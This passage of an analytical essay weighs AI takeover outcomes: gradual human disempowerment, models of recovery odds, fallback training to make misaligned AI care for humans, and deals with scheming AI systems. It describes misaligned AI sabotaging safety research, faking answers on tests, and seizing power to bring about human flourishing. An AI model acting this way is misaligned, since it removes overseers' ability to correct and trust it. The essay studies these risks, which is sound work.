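Most of these routes are likeliest to work soon after control is lost, while humans still have useful skills, AI systems still disagree and most stars are still unclaimed. Only the rulers changing their minds, or aliens helping, could plausibly be just as likely after a million years.

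### When control slips away gradually

People would probably notice a sudden takeover and know which AI systems were responsible, but a gradual loss of control might never have such a moment. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people influence society explicitly, when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy, and implicitly, because economies and governments need their work. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed near 60 percent of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 percent. Oil-rich states that depend less on taxes tend to be less responsive to their citizens, and a state funded by AI profits might be too.

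Strikes lose their force as soon as AI can do the strikers' work, but elections, courts and property rights might keep working for years. In that time, people could try to reverse their loss of control by law. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI-generated revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting AI ownership of assets. They expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, because countries that give up the economic benefits of AI may fall behind those that don't. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

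Using one means of influence to protect another can backfire. A government could tax AI companies and support everyone who had lost a job, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them.

David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, told Wilbin that activism would be the last source of influence for people with nothing to contribute economically. He thinks the state would collapse if 30 or 40 percent of the population had time to block roads all day, so governments would feel forced to restrict protest. He also thinks people could live comfortably for a long time, in luxury apartments, while the machine economy grows around them. The danger would come later, when land, power or some other basic resource became scarce and people had to compete with machines for it.

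Kulveit and colleagues claim that this process could plausibly end in human extinction. In what they call relative disempowerment, people may keep getting richer while their influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. AI companies could bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until people could no longer afford necessities, and the supply chains people rely on could disappear for lack of customers. They quote Andrew Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede the Earth to AI in a way that led to extinction. He placed most of that probability in the 2030s, with the last humans dying in the 2040s.

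Duvenaud is less certain about this part of the argument. Keeping humans alive would be very cheap, and he admits he has no decisive reason why they couldn't live forever on a small share of the machine economy's income. A commenter on a post by thezvi called gradual disempowerment a problem, but "not really an existential threat by itself". Ryan Greenblatt's estimate for sudden takeovers also suggests that even a weak wish to keep humans alive would often be enough to save them.

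However, if humans lost control to a market, no ruler could hand it back, because no ruler would have it. Every AI company might slightly prefer that humans survive and still outbid them for farmland, just as every fishing crew might want the fish to survive and still catch too many. *Human empowerment in an AI society* describes a similar kind of disempowerment, in which everyone is stuck in a situation nobody wanted, like nations in an endless arms race. Regaining control would require an agreement among all the competitors, and humans might have little left to offer them.

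The philosopher Petr Jedlička doubts that people would let the process get that far. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that the paper he is criticizing includes only feedback that makes the loss of control worse. People's expectations can change what happens, as when customers who believe a bank is about to fail make it fail by withdrawing their money. The expectation of powerful AI might therefore set off political movements and conflicts large enough to redirect its development before it arrives. He calls such a break a "social singularity" and thinks that AI's progress through society could branch, reverse or change abruptly.

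Jedlička's objection is persuasive as long as people still have jobs, votes and soldiers on their side, but it gives less reason to expect recovery once they have lost them. A backlash could also fail, or provoke the restrictions on protest that Duvenaud fears. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, but they think AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion.

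People might also not care enough to resist. *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025) raises the objection that most individuals already live without the kind of control that would be lost. If losing it would change little for them, the people best placed to reverse the process in its early years would have little personal reason to try.

Gradual loss of control offers more time for recovery than a sudden takeover, but it gives people no clear signal of when to act. The two can also happen in sequence. Duvenaud thinks humanity will most likely lose some control gradually before misaligned AI, or a much faster takeover, ends the process.

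### What the chance of recovery is worth

A simple model can show how much the prospect of recovery adds to the value of survival. The numbers are invented. Each year, humans under AI rule have a chance r of regaining control and a chance d of dying out, and both chances stay the same until one of these things happens. The chance that they ever regain control is

r + (1 − r − d) × r + (1 − r − d)² × r + … = r / (r + d)

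If the yearly chance of regaining control, r, is 0.01 percent and the yearly chance of extinction, d, is 0.03 percent, the chance of regaining control before extinction is r / (r + d), or 25 percent. The average wait until either recovery or extinction is 1 / (r + d), or 2,500 years.

The eventual chance of recovery depends only on the ratio of r to d. Doubling r to 0.02 percent or halving d to 0.015 percent raises that chance to 40 percent, although the average wait is 2,000 years in the first case and 4,000 in the second. Survivors of a nuclear war would probably have a much higher r than people under AI rule, so ranking a major catastrophe below AI tyranny looks odd over a long enough period.

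The *option value* of survival is the extra value it has because it keeps recovery possible. If r is zero, the option value is zero however long people survive, and survival is worth only what life under AI rule is worth. Anyone who ranks permanent disempowerment above extinction can't appeal to the hope of recovery, because permanent disempowerment by definition never ends. The hope of recovery is a reason to value survival without control only if the loss of control might be temporary.

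Recovery is also worth less if AI systems have already claimed most of the resources. Suppose the unclaimed share shrinks at a yearly rate k, and humans can use whatever is left when they regain control. The share they can expect, counting extinction as zero, is approximately

r / (r + d + k)

| How fast the unclaimed share shrinks | Chance of regaining control | Expected share of resources |
|---|---|---|
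| It doesn't shrink | 25% | 25% |
| It halves every 1,000 years | 25% | 9% |
| It halves every 100 years | 25% | 1.4% |
| AI systems irrevocably claim everything at once | 25% | 0% |

These shares can change which policies look best for the long future. In the earlier choice between two projects, helping humans keep control was about 100 million times as valuable as making a takeover less deadly, because custody was worth only one billionth of flourishing. If custody comes with an expected 1.4 percent share of the universe, and value grows in proportion to resources, helping humans keep control is only about seven times as valuable. At 9 percent the two projects are almost equally valuable, and at 25 percent making a takeover less deadly is more than three times as valuable as helping humans keep control. Someone who cares only about the long future may therefore have good reason to prefer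 custody to extinction, if humans can regain control and AI systems don't quickly claim everything.

Assuming that r stays constant is probably too generous, since MacAskill's escape velocity and the loss of human skills both suggest that r would fall. If r starts at 0.01 percent but halves every 1,000 years while d stays the same, the chance of regaining control drops from 25 percent to just under 10 percent, before counting any lost resources. If d also falls towards zero, a third outcome becomes possible, in which humans remain in custody for as long as the universe can support them.

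For people now alive, how long recovery takes matters as much as whether it happens. At the original constant rates, someone with 40 years left has about a 0.4 percent chance of seeing humans regain control. Over the 1,400 years of life that Bostrom imagines medicine allowing, the chance would be about 11 percent. If life in custody were worse than death, the years of waiting would count against survival.

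## What calling survival "least bad" can hide

Even if humans never regain control, the published orderings still place a comfortable life under AI rule above extinction, which makes it the least bad of the failures. The case against describing it that way has four steps:

1. Rankings put survival without control at the top of the failures.
2. Readers take this to mean that it would be a tolerable result.
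3. If the loss of control is permanent, humanity loses nearly all of the future's potential value anyway.
4. People therefore try less hard to prevent it than they should.

The orderings support the claim about rankings, but only for custodial survival. The twelve-place list ranks extinction above takeovers whose survivors would rather be dead. "Survival is the least bad failure" is therefore true of only some kinds of survival, and readers can't tell from the phrase alone which kind the writer meant.

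There is only indirect evidence that readers take "least bad" to mean "tolerable." Most respondents to the small Effective Altruism Forum poll did not count disempowerment as doom, but they may have held that view before they saw any ranking. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* provides slight evidence against this reading. The statement, which the Center for AI Safety published in 2023, called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and 59 percent of Americans in an earlier survey agreed with it. Among those who disagreed, 23.4 percent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, but some of them still accepted that it may pose other risks. A better test would describe the same future to everyone, call it "the least bad failure" for a random half, and ask how much each person would give up to prevent it.

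The claim about lost value combines arithmetic, a forecast and a moral view. A reserve on Earth is certainly a tiny share of the reachable universe, but humans might not be confined to it forever. Whether a tiny share of resources means a tiny share of value depends on how value grows with resources and on what the AI systems do with the rest. Someone who cares only about people now alive can reject the step from resources to value, and then has much less reason to object to calling survival "least bad".

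The claim about effort is conjecture. Hearing that AI would probably spare humanity might make some people relax, but it might lead others who dismiss extinction as science fiction to start worrying about losing control. Nesov thinks the distinction is useful because it encourages developers to make AI systems care slightly about people, but he regrets that it also gives them another argument for racing one another. Each developer could presumably say that its own AI would be the kindest ruler.

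*Levels of Doom* describes another way people could overlook the distinction. Somebody who wants superintelligence for its own sake might promote it as a practical source of abundance and stability, and treat the gap between disempowerment and eutopia as a subtlety. Telling this person that extinction would be terrible would accomplish little, because they think it is unlikely and beside the point.

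### One future, two descriptions

Nesov points out that "humanity survives" and "humanity is permanently disempowered" can describe the same outcomes with very different emotional force. People tend to compare the first with extinction and the second with flourishing. Using his estimates, if extinction has a 30 percent chance and permanent disempowerment makes up 90 percent of the rest, humanity has a 70 percent chance of surviving but a 93 percent chance of ending up either extinct or permanently disempowered.

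He suggests that the wording can distort probabilities as well as values. People who want to believe that humanity survives may move probability from extinction to disempowerment. People who doubt that AI systems would share the universe with powerless humans may move it from flourishing to disempowerment. Suppose someone starts with 30 percent for extinction, 30 for disempowerment and 40 for flourishing. If they move 10 points from extinction and 15 from flourishing for both reasons, disempowerment rises to 55 percent without any new evidence about how AI systems would behave.

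As an exercise, Nesov proposes leaving out the middle category almost entirely. Anyone hoping for survival then has to argue that flourishing is more likely, while anyone who doubts that AI systems would share has to argue that extinction is more likely.

Excluding permanent disempowerment is a good test of whether an estimate rests on reasons or on mood, but it could distort the final forecast. Permanent disempowerment might be the most likely outcome, as Nesov believes, and excluding it would then assign most of the probability to the wrong outcomes. He also hasn't shown that forecasters actually make these mistakes.

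### Replies to the charge

One reply is that people can rank bad outcomes without endorsing any of them. A surgeon who prefers amputation to death isn't recommending amputation to healthy people. Ranking failures is also necessary for the work proposed in Foundational Research Institute's *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016). The paper argues that things can go wrong to very different degrees, so some people should work on averting the worst outcomes while others aim for the best.

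People who work on improving outcomes after an AI takeover often say plainly that they would rather prevent one. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) describes its backup plans as significantly worse than building AI systems that are aligned and accept human correction. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* guesses that influencing futures without human control is less important than keeping control, but calls this guess historically very unstable. Such statements answer the accusation that this work endorses takeover, but they don't help readers who come across the ranking without them.

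Another reply is that extinction makes a clearer public warning than permanent disempowerment. Almost everyone understands and opposes extinction, whereas permanent disempowerment takes several paragraphs to explain, and some listeners will find it appealing. This is partly why Nesov wants campaigns against extinction to stay focused on it.

A clear warning may still fail to move people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 people in the United States. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages and chose which would be most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Existential risk scored lowest of six themes, while jobs and children scored highest. The method measures only relative appeal, so the extinction messages might still have persuaded people who saw no other messages.

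Trippenbach and colleagues didn't test disempowerment as a theme, so their experiment can't show whether it would have done better than extinction. Their earlier research is weak evidence that it might have. People in focus groups often talked about respect and about being replaceable, and many saw AI as something that happens to them. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* found that the arguments that most raised people's estimates of doom were about ordinary human processes getting out of control. That is closer to a gradual loss of control than to a machine that kills everyone. But worrying about a job is very different from worrying about who will own the galaxies, and a campaign about jobs might not mention the permanent loss of control.

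Ryan Greenblatt gives a different reason not to worry much about the label. In his notes for Redwood Research, he says that on typical worldviews, people probably shouldn't act very differently if they expect a takeover to kill 90 percent of people rather than 25 percent, or if they expect a 90 percent chance of extinction rather than 10 percent. Either way, humans lose control and the future is probably much less good.

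He is right about the long future if nearly all its value is lost in both cases. For people now alive, the value of preventing a takeover depends on how many people it would kill. If life under AI rule is 90 percent as good as flourishing, a takeover that kills 25 percent of people loses 32.5 percent of the value of flourishing, and one that kills 90 percent loses 91 percent, so preventing the deadlier takeover is 2.8 times as valuable. Both are worth preventing, so the difference changes a decision only when prevention has a downside, such as delaying medical advances by slowing AI development.

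### A fallback concern for humans

The ranking has more influence on plans for what happens if alignment fails. Forethought suggests trying to make even misaligned AI systems care enough about people to leave them a "small utopia", while the systems use most of the universe for their own ends. It also hopes to avoid spiteful preferences, which would lead AI systems to treat frustrating what others want as an end in itself. These traits might be easier to instil than corrigibility, the willingness to accept human correction. Under certain kinds of training, AI systems could commonly have some wish for humans to do well by human standards, even if corrigibility is rare.

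The main difficulty is testing. Developers can't easily show an AI system a realistic world in which humans have already lost control, and training it on examples may change its behaviour only in situations like those examples. As a last resort, developers could train several models under different conditions and deploy whichever scores best. Forethought calls this a "hail-mary effort", partly because the models might work out what the test is for and fake their answers. Training could also produce a near miss, a slightly wrong form of concern for humans, which might be worse than indifference.

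Some of this work is useful however one ranks survival without control against extinction. MacAskill and Davidson (2026) argue in *The importance of AI character* that an AI system's character affects both the chance of a takeover and the value of the world after one. For instance, an AI with the wrong goals might still cooperate if it were highly averse to risk, which would make a takeover less likely.

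Caring about people could give an AI system its own reason to seize power. Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* recommends training AI systems to benefit society without being asked, mainly because of the good they could do while humans are in charge. It acknowledges that an AI might take over to bring about human flourishing, or a distorted version of it. Developers could limit this danger by teaching virtues and simple rules instead of goals, restricting the drive to benefit society to particular contexts, and ranking it below honesty and accepting correction. Forethought expects drives limited in these ways to add little takeover risk, but most of the limits also give up some of the benefits.

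These drives would also make misalignment harder to recognise. If a purely obedient AI sabotaged alignment research, its developers would know that something had gone badly wrong. An AI with social concerns might do so because it thought the research would help somebody seize power. A commenter on *Claude's new constitution*, a LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's document on how its AI should behave, objected that giving AI complicated goals removes the clearest warning sign that people could agree to act on. Anthropic's *Claude new constitution* puts not undermining human oversight ahead of acting on good values, which reduces the problem if training produces that priority.

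### Deals with AI systems

Developers could also offer misaligned AI systems something in return for cooperation. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* focuses on systems too weak to have more than about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. The developer would donate money to a foundation that represents the AI's interests. In return, the AI would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety work and report security holes. Most of the money would stay invested until humans had better tools to check whether the AI had kept its word. Such deals are meant to stop later, more dangerous systems from taking over, so people can support them however they rank custody.

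Stronger AI systems would demand much more. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* considers an AI that values each additional unit of resources equally and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over. A takeover attempt is worth half the universe to it, so humans would have to offer it more than half to dissuade it from trying.

Whether humans should accept those terms depends on what they think a takeover would be like. Measured by the value of the long-term future, the deal leaves them slightly less than 0.5 of the potential. Refusing is worth 0.5 if a successful takeover leaves nothing of value, so it is slightly better than the deal unless the conflict itself would destroy a lot. For people now alive, nearly half the universe is about as good as all of it, so the deal is worth about 1. Refusing is worth 0.5 to them if a takeover means extinction, but 0.95 if it means custody worth 0.9. Expecting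 custody instead of extinction therefore reduces the deal's advantage over refusing by nine tenths, from about 0.5 to about 0.05.

Forethought proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse, so that they would, for example, take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Humans could then offer them much less. An AI would still have to believe that humans would pay, and Redwood Research notes that an implausibly generous offer might make it more suspicious.

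### A policy that lowers extinction risk but raises takeover risk

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a developer can train its AI systems to care about human survival in their own right. Without this training, there is a 20 percent chance of a takeover, and half of takeovers end in extinction. With it, the systems are more willing to act on their own judgment, so the chance of a takeover rises to 25 percent, but only a fifth of takeovers end in extinction. Humanity flourishes in every future without a takeover.

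| | Flourishing | Custody | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the policy | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| With the policy | 75% | 20% | 5% |

The policy halves the risk of extinction. If flourishing is worth 1, extinction 0 and custody c, the policy gains 0.10 × c and loses 0.05, so it is worthwhile only if c is above 0.5. The next table applies several sets of values.

| Values | Without the policy | With the policy | Better choice |
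|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive, with custody worth 0.9 | 0.890 | 0.930 | Policy |
| The same, but 35% of people die in takeovers that leave survivors | 0.859 | 0.867 | Policy, barely |
| Custody worth 0.9, but with a 4% chance of torment worth −10 instead | 0.846 | 0.843 | No policy, barely |
| Long future, with no recovery | 0.800 | 0.750 | No policy |
| Long future, with humans expecting to recover 25% of resources | 0.825 | 0.800 | No policy |
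| Long future, with AI successors worth 0.7 whether or not humans survive | 0.940 | 0.925 | No policy |

The policy appeals mainly to people who care most about those now alive and expect custody to be pleasant. Even for them, the benefit is smaller than the fall in extinction risk suggests. If takeovers with survivors kill nobody, the policy lowers expected deaths from 800 million to 400 million in a population of eight billion. If those takeovers kill 35 percent of people, which is about Greenblatt's average for takeovers without extinction, expected deaths fall only from 1.08 billion to 960 million, because the policy makes takeovers more frequent and the added deaths offset most of the lives saved by the lower extinction risk.

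In one illustration of how much reducing AI risk is worth, MacAskill in effect gave every takeover a value of zero. On that assumption, the developer's policy has a drawback and no benefit, even though it could save everyone now alive.

Nesov doubts that many people hold the values that favour this kind of trade. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he says that the remaining arguments for building AI quickly mostly put the health and lifespan of people now alive ahead of humanity's whole future. But few people choose cryonics, which would preserve their bodies in the hope that later technology could revive them, so he suspects that few take the argument seriously. One commenter declined cryonics because he doubted that a revived copy would continue his experience, and that anyone would keep the equipment running through a period of upheaval. Such doubts make the unpopularity of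 cryonics weak evidence about how much people value a longer life.

The developer might also have a third option, which is to give concern for humans a low priority, below accepting correction. Suppose this kept the chance of takeover down to 21 percent while still cutting extinction to a fifth of takeovers. The policy would then be worthwhile for anyone who valued custody above about 0.15, including the person in the table who expects humans to recover a quarter of the universe. Looking for such a version is probably more useful than arguing about whether the original is worth losing 0.05 of flourishing.

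### What a ranking should state

*Varieties of doom* complains that people slide between several meanings of "doom" in a way that creates an illusion of agreement. "Least bad" can do the same, since people who value custody at 0.9 and at one billionth can both use the phrase sincerely. A ranking can prevent this by stating five things:

- *Scale of value.* Whose interests count, and how far is each outcome from extinction and from flourishing? An order without distances can't settle the developer's choice.
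- *Time horizon.* Does the ranking cover the next century or the whole future? An outcome that counts as survival in 2100 might count as extinction later.
- *Permanence.* Can humans regain control, and how likely are they to do so?
- *Welfare threshold.* How many people survive, and how bad can their lives be before the outcome drops below extinction?
- *Share of resources.* What do humans keep, and could they ever get more?

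A complete entry takes only a few sentences, for example: "AI systems take over without killing anyone. Humans keep the Earth but never regain control, and nearly all of them would, on reflection, choose the lives they have. For people now alive, over their own lifetimes, this is worth 90% as much as flourishing. For the long future, it is worth far less than one billionth as much, if value grows with resources and the AI systems create no value of their own."
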